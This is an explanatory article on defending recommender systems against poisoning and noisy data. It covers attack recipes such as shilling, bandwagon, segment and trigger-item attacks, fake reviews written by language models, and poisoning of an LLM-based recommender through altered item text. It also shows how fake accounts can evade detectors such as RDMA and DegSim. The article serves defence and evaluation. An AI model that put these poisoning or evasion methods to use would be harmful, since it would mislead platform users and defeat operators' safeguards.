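# Defending recommender systems against manipulation and noisy data: the methods and what they cost

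## What recommender systems learn from, and how bad data gets in

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person is most likely to want from a catalogue too large to browse. Amazon and Alibaba use them to suggest products, and YouTube and Netflix use them to suggest videos. The systems learn from what people have clicked, bought, watched and rated, so mistakes and lies in those records change what they recommend. Robustness here means how little a recommender's output or quality changes when part of its training data is wrong. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004), an early study of deliberate manipulation, describes producers feeding false opinions to a recommender so that it would favour their goods over their competitors'.

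### The table of users and items

Collaborative filtering recommends items to a user based on the recorded behaviour of many users, without needing to know what the items are. It uses a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each filled cell records one interaction, such as a click, a purchase or a rating. The rows below come from *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005), whose example is an invented bookshop where readers rate books from 0 to 1.

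| | Item1 | Item2 | Item3 | Item4 | Item5 | Item6 | Correlation with Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | ? | |
| User6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| User4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| User3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | 0.0 | 0.97 |

To predict whether Alice will like Item6, the oldest method, user-based collaborative filtering, finds the readers whose rows of ratings are most like hers and uses their ratings of Item6. User3 has nearly the same tastes as Alice and gave Item6 the lowest possible rating, so the system predicts 0.0 and doesn't recommend the book. Item-based collaborative filtering compares columns instead. It finds the books whose ratings across all readers are most like those of Item6, then predicts from Alice's own ratings of those books.

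Ratings are explicit feedback, because the user states an opinion. Most of what a website collects is implicit feedback, behaviour such as clicks, viewing times and purchases, from which the system has to infer preference. Implicit feedback takes no effort from the user and accumulates in any server log, but it is less informative. Burke and colleagues point out that if a visitor spends longer on page B than on page A, the site may conclude that she liked B more, but not that she disliked A.

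Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, note that the empty cells are also ambiguous. A customer who has not bought a book may have no interest in it, or may buy it next week.

### Scoring an item by multiplying two embeddings

Matrix factorisation replaces the search for similar rows with a learned model. It represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers, an embedding, and scores a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products:

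score(u, i) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ

Here w is the embedding of user u, h is the embedding of item i, and k is the number of entries in each. Rendle and colleagues used 16 entries in one experiment. Training sets the entries so that the scores fit the table, and nobody assigns a meaning to any entry.

Suppose a system uses embeddings of length two. A reader's embedding is (1.0, 0.5), and that of a novel she has clicked is (0.8, 0.6), so the novel scores 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1. A cookbook she has not clicked has the embedding (0.2, 0.4) and scores 0.4, so the system would show her the novel first.

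Rendle and colleagues object to the obvious way of setting these numbers when the data contain only clicks, which is to write 1 in the filled cells and 0 in the empty ones and train the model to reproduce both. They argue that the items a system will later have to rank are exactly those in the empty cells, so a model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly would score them all 0 and could not rank them.

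Their alternative, Bayesian Personalised Ranking (BPR), trains on triples: a user u, an item i that u has interacted with, and an item j that u has not. It assumes that u prefers i to j, and it draws no conclusion about two items that u has both seen or both not seen. Written as a quantity to make small, as in *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021), the loss for one triple is

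loss(u, i, j) = −ln σ(score(u, i) − score(u, j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, which BPR treats as the probability that the user prefers i. For the reader above, the difference is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, σ(0.7) is 0.67 and the loss is 0.40. If she had clicked the cookbook instead of the novel, the difference would be −0.7, σ would be 0.33 and the loss 1.10. Rendle and colleagues add a penalty on large embeddings to keep the model from memorising the data.

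Each training step draws a triple at random and shifts its three embeddings slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1 and the penalty left out, one step on the novel triple widens the gap between the two books from 0.70 to 0.80.

The size of each shift is proportional to 1 − σ, so the interactions that least fit the model's current scores move it most. If a user clicks an item by mistake and the model scores that item 2 points below the one it is compared with, the factor is 0.88. For a click on an item that already scores 2 points higher, the factor is 0.12. The mistaken click therefore shifts the model more than seven times as much. A click that reflects a real new interest has the same effect, so the two are hard to tell apart.

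A sequential model reads each user's interactions in order and predicts the next one, whereas matrix factorisation treats them as an unordered set. One stray click at the end of the sequence can therefore change the sequential model's next recommendations.

### Measuring the quality of a list

To test a recommender, researchers hide some of each user's interactions, train on the rest, and check whether the hidden items appear near the top of its recommendations. One common measure is the hit ratio, or HR@k. The survey *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023; published in ACM Computing Surveys in 2026) defines it as the fraction of the hidden items that appear among the first k recommendations. Other papers call that quantity Recall@k and use HR@k for the share of users with at least one hit. The two definitions give the same result when each user has a single hidden item.

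NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) is also higher when the hits are nearer the top of the list. A hit at position p adds 1 / log₂(p + 1) to the total, which is then divided by the highest total any ordering could reach.

Suppose a user has three hidden items, A, B and C, and the system's top five are P, A, Q, B, R. Two of the three appear, so HR@5 is 0.67. The hit at position 2 adds 0.63 and the hit at position 4 adds 0.43, for a total of 1.06. A perfect list would have A, B and C in the first three places and score 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13, so NDCG@5 is 1.06 / 2.13, or 0.50. If A and B moved up to the first two places, HR@5 would stay at 0.67 but NDCG@5 would rise to 0.77.

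### Fake accounts

Bad data comes from people who want to distort the recommendations (malicious noise) and from ordinary users whose recorded behaviour doesn't accurately reflect their preferences (natural noise). *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (2025) traces this distinction to O'Mahony and colleagues in 2006 and notes that natural noise has had less attention.

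Attackers usually cannot change the record of what genuine customers did. According to Zhang and colleagues, that leaves them with falsifying item information, such as descriptions, or injecting fake users. Researchers study injection more often, under the names shilling, profile injection and data poisoning.

In the bookshop, an author called Eve wants to sell Item6. She opens an account, copies Alice's ratings of the first four books (1.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6), and gives Item6 the top rating of 1.0. Her account now has a correlation of 1.0 with Alice's, so it replaces User3 as the nearest neighbour and changes the prediction for Item6 from 0.0 to 1.0. Using three neighbours does not help, because Eve has opened five accounts and two of them are among Alice's three nearest neighbours.

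Few attackers know their victims' ratings this precisely, and the early literature classifies attacks by how they work without that knowledge. The slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems* divide a fake profile into four parts. The target item is the one the attacker wants recommended more often (a push attack) or less often (a nuke attack). Selected items are chosen to make the account resemble particular users. Filler items make the profile look like a normal customer's. The fourth part is the rest of the catalogue, which the attacker leaves unrated. Filler originally meant items rated at random. Zhang and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any item in the profile that does not have the highest rating in a push attack or the lowest in a nuke attack. Detection methods often measure how the ratings of these items vary.

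Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, compare the main recipes by what the attacker must know and how many ratings she must enter:

- In a random attack, the filler ratings are random values around the average rating of the whole site. Almost anyone can estimate that average, but the attack does little damage.
- In an average attack, each filler item gets a rating close to its own average. This needs much more knowledge and works much better against user-based filtering, even with only a small set of filler items.
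- A bandwagon attack adds top ratings for best-sellers. Most customers have rated a few best-sellers, so the fake account resembles many of them, and finding out what sells well takes no inside knowledge.
- A segment attack gives top ratings to items that one group of users likes. Eve, if she wrote children's fantasy, would choose the Harry Potter books and give other items the lowest rating.

The average and bandwagon attacks largely fail against item-based filtering because Eve controls whole rows of the table but only a few cells in any column. The segment attack avoids this problem by having her accounts give Item6 and the Harry Potter books the same rating. This makes their columns more similar, so the system recommends Item6 to readers who liked Harry Potter.

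The same fake profiles also work against matrix factorisation, which doesn't use neighbours, because they change the embeddings during training. Each BPR step on a fake account's click on the target item adds a small multiple of the account's embedding to the item's. Training on the filler and selected items pulls the account's embedding towards those of real users who chose the same items, so the target's score rises for those users. Implicit feedback has no ratings, so the attacker chooses only which items each account clicks. Burke and colleagues noted that the attacker would need a software agent to browse the site, and thought this well within attackers' abilities.

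### Accidents and misread behaviour

Natural noise enters the data without anyone intending to manipulate the system. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to human error, uncertainty and ambiguous behaviour, and name accidental clicks and gifts as examples. If a man buys a doll for his niece, the purchase is deliberate and the record is accurate, but the shop may keep offering him dolls because it treats somebody else's preference as his.

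Shared accounts continuously mix several people's tastes. When parents and children watch through one login, their combined history looks like that of one person who likes both cartoons and crime drama, and the model learns a single embedding for all of them. Clickbait attracts real interest that ends a few seconds after the page opens, so a system that records only clicks can't distinguish a misleading headline from a good article. Wrong personal details and mislabelled items also add noise, though Zhang and colleagues found little research on them.

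BPR turns all of these into triples that record a preference the user does not have. Unlike the fake accounts in an attack, which contain nothing useful and can be deleted, these errors are mixed in with useful data from genuine customers. If an account has five misclicks among two hundred purchases, deleting it would do more harm than the misclicks, because it would remove most of the system's information about that customer.

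### Why an open system cannot keep bad data out

Burke and colleagues observe that in most information systems, an unknown user who could change how the system behaves would be a security breach. Recommender systems are designed to allow this, since anyone may register and what they do becomes training data. Van Roy and Yan, who study the manipulation of collaborative filtering, give the example of a vendor who opens several accounts and uses each to praise his own product and mark down his rivals'. Mobasher and colleagues mention that a site can make this harder by limiting how quickly a new account builds up a profile, which favours attacks that need only a few short profiles.

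Verifying that every account belongs to a real person would not remove natural noise, because a click is not a statement of preference. Sites could ask users to confirm what they like, but they would then collect far less data, and they rely on implicit feedback because it is easy to collect. So designers mostly accept that some of the table is wrong and try to limit how the errors affect the recommendations.

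### Six families of defence

Zhang and colleagues sort the defences into six families, three for each source of bad data. They cover only corrupted training data, because collaborative filtering in its usual form cannot handle a new user until someone updates the model. Among other surveys, *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) divides the field into adversarial and non-adversarial robustness, while *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) covers attacks, noise and distribution shift, where the conditions of use differ from those in the training data.

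| Family | What it does | What it mainly changes | Designed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster detection | Identifies fake accounts, then removes them or reduces their weight | Data | Malicious attacks |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on the worst small disturbance found at each step | Loss | Malicious attacks |
| Certified robustness | Proves that a stated part of the output cannot change under any attack up to a given size | Guarantee | Malicious attacks |
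| Regularisation | Adds a penalty that discourages the model from fitting erratic detail | Loss | Natural noise |
| Purification | Identifies unreliable interactions of genuine users, then removes, down-weights or corrects them | Data | Natural noise |
| Self-supervised learning | Adds a second training task, such as restoring records that the designers corrupted on purpose | Loss | Natural noise |

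The third column is simplified. For example, reducing an account's weight leaves the data unchanged and shrinks that account's share of the loss, while some forms of adversarial training add user profiles to the data.

The last column shows which source of bad data each method was designed for, but some methods help against both. Zhang and colleagues list RocSE under both adversarial training and purification, because it perturbs the model's parameters during training and also treats an interaction as probable noise when the user's and item's embeddings are dissimilar. That test can catch a fake account's click on an unrelated target as well as a misclick. But unlike misclicks, which scatter across the catalogue, an attacker's accounts all agree on the target. If there are enough of them, a filter that treats agreement between users as a sign of reliability may keep the fake interactions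 and discard genuine but unusual ones.

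## Choosing the threat to defend against and measuring robustness

Judging a defence requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, how many accounts she controls, what she knows about the system and which records she can change. Published tests differ on all four, and some give the attacker sixty times as many fake accounts as others.

### What the attacker wants and can do

Most research assumes that the attacker wants to promote an item. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that demotion gets less attention because an attacker can bury an item by promoting others above it. An untargeted attack instead tries to make recommendations worse for everybody. According to *Towards Robust Recommendation*, such attacks are rarer in practice because they demand more of the attacker, though researchers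 often use them to test models. The attacker's likely goal depends on who would profit. A seller gains from promoting his own goods, while a rival platform might gain if the service recommends badly.

The attacker's budget is the number of fake accounts and the number of interactions in each. Xu, Wu and Lian (2023), in *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense*, add about 3% fake users, each rating no more items than the average user, arguing that longer profiles would trigger anomaly detection. On MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings from 6,040 people, 3% is about 180 accounts, while on a platform with a million users it would be 30,000.

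An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, grey-box if she knows only which algorithm it uses, and black-box if she knows neither. She may also have all or only part of the training data. Xu and colleagues assume that she knows the model fully and has all of the training data, because a defence that holds against such an attacker should hold against weaker ones. Yang and colleagues object that real attackers seldom have such access. Attacks designed around full access are less effective without it, so a system that resists them may look more robust than it is.

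Besides opening fake accounts, sellers can alter the text and images on their own product pages, which a defence that examines only accounts would miss. In *Poison-RAG*, Nazary, Deldjoo and Di Noia (2025) changed item tags and descriptions to influence a recommender in which a language model works from retrieved item text. They found popular items easier to manipulate than obscure ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, a doctoral thesis, has a chapter on poisoning multimedia recommenders with doctored images.

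Xu and colleagues also describe the defender's knowledge and goals, which many threat models leave out. Their defender owns the system and sees all its data but doesn't know the attack method or the target items. In their account, a good defence keeps the target items' exposure where it was before the attack, keeps recommendations accurate and adds little delay.

Natural noise has no attacker, so its threat model specifies only what fraction of the recorded interactions are wrong and which items they involve.

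### What the attacks of 2025 and 2026 changed

Platforms have been somewhat reassured by the cost of fake accounts, but a recent attack needs far fewer of them. Earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to more than 1% of the user base to have a noticeable effect, or more than 10,000 on a site with a million users. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cut this to between 0.05% and 0.1%, or as few as 500 accounts on the same site. Its fake accounts promote a "trigger" item that is easier to get recommended to the intended audience, and they also interact with the target item. The system learns to associate the two, so the target benefits from the trigger's exposure. The segment attack of 2005 also tied a target to items that a group already liked, but it didn't search for the easiest item to promote.

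On Amazon book data with fake accounts at 0.1% of users, the attack put the target item in the top 20 for 1.14% of the real users tested, while the closest earlier method reached none of them. With fake accounts at 0.05%, the attack reached 0.38%. If that rate held on a site with a million users, 500 fake accounts would put the item in the top 20 for about 3,800 people. Mao and colleagues did not test the attack against registration limits, bot detection or other platform controls. They also warn that using few accounts does not guarantee concealment, because a pair of items that recurs in every fake profile may be a clue.

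Written reviews used to be a weak point of fake profiles because earlier attacks generated them with GPT-2, an older language model whose text repeated itself and got facts wrong. Yang and colleagues use a newer model that works from text and images. They show it retrieved examples of reviews and adjust the profiles using feedback from a stand-in recommender and a stand-in detector. In their experiments, these profiles were better than those of earlier attacks at transferring to unfamiliar recommenders and evading detection. Clumsy writing is therefore a less reliable sign of a fake account than it was, and a recommender that learns preferences from reviews takes in false text along with the false ratings.

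Generative recommenders, a newer kind of system, write out the identifier of the next item piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence, instead of scoring every candidate item. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested them with fake histories making up 1% of the training data. On Amazon's industrial and scientific products, histories of random items followed by the target item raised the target's chance of appearing in the top ten by 0.1 percentage points. When each fake history had a popular item just before the target, the gain was 43.3 points among users whose own history ended with that popular item. The corresponding gain on a set of short videos was 9.8 points.

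The attack has little effect on users in other contexts, so it is hard to see in averages. If one user in a hundred had just bought the popular item, a 43-point gain among those users would raise the target's average exposure by less than half a point. A defender who expects this kind of attack has to measure exposure separately for users who have just interacted with each popular item.

| Work | Goal | Size of the attack | What the attacker knows | What she adds |
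|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Promote five unpopular items | About 3% of users | All the data and the whole model | Ratings |
| Mao and colleagues | Promote an item to a chosen group | 0.1% or 0.05% of users | Part of the data, or data from a related site | Clicks or purchases |
| Yang and colleagues | Promote an item | A limited number of profiles | Part of the data | Ratings and written reviews |
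| Zhang, Duan and colleagues | Promote an item to users who have just chosen a popular one | 1% of histories or fewer | The catalogue and the lists the live system returns | Interaction histories |

### Manipulation outside the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues cite three press investigations that show people feeding platforms false data on a large scale. In 2018 the New York Times described a trade in fake YouTube views, and the BBC reported that false reviews could affect £23 billion of spending by British customers. In 2021 the Guardian reported that Facebook employees had found more than 30 cases of political manipulation on the platform, involving 25 countries. These figures count the false input or the money exposed to it, but they don't measure how much the false input changed anyone's recommendations.

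Evidence of attacks on recommendations themselves comes mostly from experiments. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have successfully attacked YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp, and that Amazon, Sony and eBay have reported attacks on their own systems. The threat is real, but the usual size of an attack is unknown, so defenders have little beyond the cost of an account to guide them when they choose an attack budget for their tests.

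### A formal definition

Zhang and colleagues define a robust recommender as one whose test performance changes by no more than a set amount under any corruption of limited size. Let D be the clean training data and Δ the corruption, meaning whatever someone adds or changes. Let Q(D) be the quality, on a fixed set of test interactions, of the model trained on D. The system is robust if

|Q(D) − Q(D + Δ)| ≤ τ for every Δ whose size is at most B

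B is the largest corruption the defender wants to withstand, and τ (tau) is the largest change in quality she will accept. With B set at 60 fake accounts and τ at 0.01, the system passes if no group of up to 60 fake accounts can move the quality score by more than 0.01, whatever they click.

An experiment can show that a recommender isn't robust by finding one attack that succeeds, but it can't prove robustness to every attack because it tests only a few. Certified methods can prove robustness in limited settings. For example, *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a certain number of a user's recommended items will remain recommended under any untargeted attack of a given size.

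The definition also measures only recommendation quality, which suits untargeted attacks better than promotion attacks. An attacker who gets her item into twentieth place on everyone's list displaces one weak recommendation per user, so the quality score may hardly change. The system would still count as robust even though the attack succeeded. Against promotion, the defender should also set the limit τ on the target item's exposure.

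### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure of robustness is the relative change in a quality score such as NDCG@k, |M′ − M| / M, where M is the score after training on clean data and M′ the score after training on corrupted data. Because it uses the absolute value, this measure doesn't distinguish gains from losses. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an attack lowered an undefended model's NDCG@20 from 0.69% to 0.67%, a relative change of 2.90%. Under the same attack, the score of a model with adversarial training rose from 0.71% to 0.73%, a relative change of 2.82%. Readers therefore need the original scores to tell whether a model got better or worse.

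For a targeted attack, researchers record the target's hit ratio, the share of users whose top k recommendations include it. Xu and colleagues chose five unpopular items as targets. No user saw them in the top k without an attack, and every user did after some attacks. Because unpopular items start with a hit ratio so close to zero, some studies report only the hit ratio after the attack. Studies of demotion also need the hit ratio from before the attack, because the target must be an item that people already see.

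The choice of k also matters. Xu and colleagues count the top 50 on their film data and the top 500 on Yelp's reviews of businesses, whereas Mao and colleagues count the top 20. An item ranked 400th would count as a hit under the top-500 rule, although few people scroll that far. For systems that predict ratings, the equivalent measure is prediction shift, the average change in the target's predicted rating. Eve's fake account in the bookshop shifted Alice's predicted rating by 1.0, the full range of the scale.

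Neither measure shows how much the lists themselves changed. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two users and k = 3:

| | Items the user wants | List before | List after | Hits before | Hits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 1 to 8 | 8, 9, 10 | 7, 8, 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Second user | 5 to 12 | 1, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 6 | 2 | 1 |

The total number of hits is three both before and after the corruption, so the hit ratio does not change. If the lists are in the order shown, the average NDCG@3 also stays at 0.50, because the first user's gain cancels the second user's loss.

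Jaccard overlap detects the difference. It divides the number of items that two lists share by the number of distinct items across both. The first user's lists share items 8 and 10 out of four distinct items (7, 8, 9 and 10), which gives 2/4, or 0.5. The second user's lists share items 1 and 6 out of 1, 3, 5 and 6, which also gives 0.5. The mean is 0.5, where 1 would mean that the lists still contained the same items. Replacing one item lowers the overlap more when lists are short, to 0.5 for lists of three but only to 0.82 for lists of ten.

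Jaccard overlap ignores order. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the lists at each depth d, from the first item alone down to the full k, and gives the upper places more weight:

RBO = (1 − p) × the sum over d from 1 to k of pᵈ⁻¹ × (items shared in the first d places) / d

Zhang and colleagues give 0.9 as the recommended value of p. For the first user, the shared fractions at depths 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1/2 and 2/3, which gives a total of 0.099. For the second user, they are 1, 1/2 and 2/3, which gives 0.199. Because the lists are cut off at three items, identical lists would score only 0.271. Dividing each total by 0.271 gives 0.37 for the first user, whose top recommendation changed, and 0.73 for the second, whose top recommendation did not.

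A recommendation list can change without getting worse. Retraining the same model on the same data from a different random starting point changes the list, so the overlap between lists means little unless the tester also reports how much retraining alone changes them.

### Scoring the defence

Many researchers use Robustness Improvement (RI), from *Fight Fire with Fire* (Wu and colleagues, 2021), to measure how much of an attack's effect a defence removes. Calculating it requires the target's hit ratio on clean data, under attack without the defence, and under attack with it.

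RI = 1 − (HR_defended − HR_clean) / (HR_attacked − HR_clean)

A defence that returns the target to its original exposure has an RI of 1, and one that has no effect has an RI of 0. In Xu and colleagues' results on film data, the target's hit ratio was zero without an attack. One older defence they report on ignores the ratings that fit the model worst. Against an attack built around influential users, it lowered the target's hit ratio from 0.998 to 0.799, an RI of 0.20. Against another attack, the hit ratio was 1.000 with and without the defence, so the RI was 0.

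The denominator should subtract the clean hit ratio, as it does in *Towards Robust Recommendation*. The formula printed by Zhang and colleagues subtracts the defended hit ratio instead, so it would divide by zero in that second case.

RI has no lower limit. On the Yelp data, the simple average attack gave its targets a hit ratio of 0.163 against an undefended model and 0.978 against one with adversarial training, for an RI of −5. RI also doesn't measure accuracy. A system that showed each user 50 random films out of 3,706 would include a given target about 1.3% of the time and score nearly 0.99, even though its recommendations would be no better than chance. Testers therefore need to report RI and recommendation quality together.

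Defences that filter out accounts have their own measures. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, and recall, the share of fake accounts that the filter flags. Suppose a site has 10,000 accounts, 100 of them fake, and the filter flags 90 fakes and 60 genuine customers. Its recall is 0.9 and its precision 0.6. If an attacker needs only five accounts, as *IndirectAD* suggests, the same filter would still flag about 60 genuine customers, and its precision would fall to 0.08 even if it caught all five fakes. Precision measured in tests with many fake accounts is therefore a poor guide to a filter's precision against a small attack.

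### How tests mislead

Researchers seldom know which clicks in a real log were mistakes, so they add artificial ones. Zhang and colleagues add random misclicks at a rate of 10% to simulate natural noise. A random click is comparatively easy to spot because it usually lands on an item unrelated to the user's other choices. Real errors have more structure, as when clickbait draws many people to the same article or a child fills a shared account's history with cartoons. A method that removes random clicks well may do little about these errors.

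Test data have the same faults as training data, since some of the interactions held out for testing are also misclicks or gifts. If one in ten of these is an error, a recommender that found every item people really wanted, and none of the errors, would score a hit ratio of 0.9. One that reproduced some of the errors could score higher.

The "clean" training data may also contain fake accounts that nobody has labelled. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems* that existing defences rarely deal with real, unlabelled data.

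Test conditions can also favour the attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on MIND, a public set of news-reading records, undefended matrix factorisation reaches an NDCG@20 of 4.57% in the noise tests but only 0.69% in the attack tests. Shorter training probably explains much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues kept to an earlier study's training schedule because, with longer training, the attack gave its target too little exposure for them to tell the defences apart. Their ranking of the defences therefore applies to a model far less accurate than one a company would deploy.

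Comparing results across papers is even harder, because they often use different datasets. Zhang and colleagues counted more than 50 datasets in the literature on robustness. Nearly half appear in a single paper, and only a fifth appear in more than three. Datasets with the same name can also contain different data, because researchers take samples from large datasets. For example, Yelp has 1,987,897 users in Zhang and colleagues' list and 14,575 in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

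Datasets vary in density as much as in size. According to *Towards Robust Recommendation*, the average user has about 166 ratings in MovieLens-1M and fewer than four in Yelp, so a fake profile of ordinary length is far shorter in Yelp. Researchers who need clicks but have ratings convert them, either by counting every rating as a positive interaction, even a one-star review, or by keeping only ratings above a threshold.

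Toolkits help researchers compare methods by running them on the same data with the same code. RecAD collects existing attacks and defences, mainly for ratings. ARLib is for implicit feedback and converts some attacks designed for ratings into clicks. *Towards Robust Recommendation* warns that this conversion may be unfair to those attacks. For example, the random and average attacks become identical without rating values. The paper also introduces its own library, ShillingREC, which handles ratings and implicit feedback separately.

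A toolkit supplies only existing attacks, but an attacker who knows about the defence would design a new one. Jia and colleagues describe this as a cat-and-mouse game, in which new attacks break existing defences and prompt new defences. Testers can anticipate this by using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The tester writes down the assumption the defence relies on, designs an attack to violate it within the same budget, and reports the worst result. Long, Chen and Chen, in *Robust Recommendation Adversarial Training Based on Self-Purification Data Sanitization*, criticise an existing form of adversarial training because its fixed strategy leaves models open to adaptive attacks.

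Xu and colleagues' own defence relies on an assumption that such a test would target. Just before recommending anything to a user, the defence briefly retrains the model on the users whose embeddings are closest to hers, 12 of them for matrix factorisation on the film data. It assumes that few of these neighbours are fake, since fake accounts are rare overall. The defence did well against seven attacks, but all seven came from earlier work and none targeted this assumption.

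An adaptive attacker would concentrate her accounts around particular readers, as Eve did when she took two of the three places nearest to Alice. With 180 accounts she could form 15 groups of 12, enough to surround readers in 15 parts of the embedding space but perhaps no more. The defence might still protect most users, but only an experiment with such an attack could show that.

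## Finding fake accounts and limiting their influence

A site can look for fake accounts before it trains the recommender, during training, or in the finished recommendations. Most detectors work before training, because an account deleted at that stage never affects the model. They calculate a few statistics for each account and use them to flag suspicious ones.

### Two statistics and how attackers avoid them

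An attacker promoting an unpopular item has to rate it well above its average. Rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) measures how far a user's ratings depart from everyone else's:

RDMA(u) = (1 / n) × the sum over the items u has rated of |r − r̄| / N

Here n is the number of items the user has rated, r is the user's rating of an item, r̄ is the item's average rating and N is the number of ratings the item has. Dividing by N gives more weight to disagreement about items with few ratings, where a false rating moves the average most.

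Suppose a fake profile has five ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. It gives the target item a 5, while the item's average is 2 from 10 ratings. The difference of 3 divided by 10 ratings contributes 0.3. The four filler items have 100 ratings each, and the profile's ratings are 0.5 away from their averages, so each contributes 0.005. The total of 0.32 divided by five items gives an RDMA of 0.064. A genuine user who rates five items with 100 ratings each, and differs from the average by a full point every time, has an RDMA of 0.01. The fake account scores about six times as high, although it is a full point or more from the average on only one item and the genuine user is on all five.

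Nearly all of the fake account's score comes from the target, so the attacker can lower it by rating more filler items. With 24 filler items instead of four, the RDMA falls to 0.017. If the target already has 1,000 ratings, as a rival's best-seller might, the five-item profile scores 0.0046, less than half the genuine user's score. A large attack also lowers the fake accounts' scores. If 100 of them each give the target a 5, its average rises from 2 to 4.7 and its count from 10 to 110, and each account's RDMA drops to 0.0045. A real enthusiast for obscure films, who rates five of them a point away from averages based on 10 ratings, scores 0.1, higher than any of the fakes.

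One variant of RDMA, weighted deviation from mean agreement (WDMA), divides by N squared. This widens the gap in the first example from sixfold to sixtyfold but penalizes people with unusual tastes even more. Other statistics compare the length of a profile with the average length, or measure how much the filler ratings vary. RDMA is useless for implicit feedback, because every recorded interaction has the same value and nobody deviates from the mean.

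Degree of similarity with top neighbours (DegSim) compares an account with the accounts most like it:

DegSim(u) = (1 / k) × the sum over u's k nearest neighbours v of correlation(u, v)

This is the same correlation as in the bookshop table, where User3 scored 0.97 with Alice. Sources disagree about which values are suspicious. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that attackers typically have lower DegSim than genuine users, whereas *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) flags accounts that are unusually similar to another account.

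The formula suggests that both can be right, for different attacks. In a random attack, the filler ratings are unrelated to anyone's tastes, so the fake accounts should correlate weakly with real users and with each other, and their DegSim should be low. In an average attack, the fake accounts all follow the same item averages, so those that share filler items should correlate strongly. If Eve pastes Alice's ratings into five accounts, each has a correlation of 1.0 with the other four. A detector therefore has to look for low values to catch random profiles and high values to catch copies. It also needs to ignore pairs of accounts with few rated items in common, because two accounts that share only two have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 unless one of them rated both items the same.

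### Detectors with and without labels

Once each account has its statistics, the detector needs a rule for separating fake accounts from real customers. The three types of detector differ in how many labelled accounts they learn from.

| Type | Labels needed | How it decides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Many accounts marked fake or genuine | Trains a classifier on the marked accounts | Misses attacks unlike its training examples |
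| Unsupervised | None | Looks for clusters or for accounts that break a general pattern | Misses fakes that resemble genuine users |
| Semi-supervised | A small marked set | Trains a first classifier, then refines it on unmarked accounts | Can reinforce its own early mistakes |

Supervised, unsupervised and semi-supervised methods for detecting fake accounts are all older than the neural recommenders they now protect. *Shilling attacks against recommender systems* (Gunes, Kaleli and colleagues, 2014) lists Burke and colleagues' classification features from 2006, Mehta's unsupervised detector from 2007 and Wu and colleagues' semi-supervised detector from 2011.

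Few sites have a large collection of confirmed fake accounts, so developers usually train supervised detectors on simulated attacks. The classifier then learns what those simulated attacks look like. The training data also contains far more genuine accounts than fake ones, which can bias the classifier towards classifying every account as genuine.

Unsupervised detectors rely on an assumption about how fake accounts are grouped instead of on labels. Some assume that fakes form a separate cluster, and others that accounts imitating real users are packed more closely together than real users are. An attacker who knows the assumption can spread her accounts out to avoid detection, and real fans who all rate the same series may form a similar cluster and be flagged by mistake.

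Semi-supervised detectors such as HySAD use a first classifier to estimate labels for the unlabeled accounts, then retrain on those estimates and repeat. If the first classifier mislabels an unfamiliar kind of fake account as a real customer, the next round of training can use that label as if it were correct.

Fraudulent Action Propagation (FAP), a detector from 2015, has performed very differently in different tests. It spreads suspicion from one account to another through the items they have in common. In Li and colleagues' tests it caught 95% of the fakes in MovieLens-1M while wrongly flagging 1.6% of genuine users. *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reports that it found 1.3% of the fraudsters when run on Yelp reviews. Zhang, Duan and colleagues tested it against the attack on generative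 recommenders described earlier. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine users, it caught between 0.0% and 1.2% of the fakes, about the same share as flagging 1% of accounts at random would have caught.

### Why most flagged accounts can be genuine

Fake accounts are rare, so even a detector with low error rates can flag mostly genuine people. On a site with 100,000 accounts, 1% of them fake, a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine users would flag 950 fake accounts and 4,950 genuine ones. Only 950 of the 5,900 flagged accounts would be fake, a precision of 16%.

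To reach 90% precision, the site would need to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%. Catching the last 5% of fakes would hardly help, because nearly all the errors come from genuine accounts, which far outnumber the fakes.

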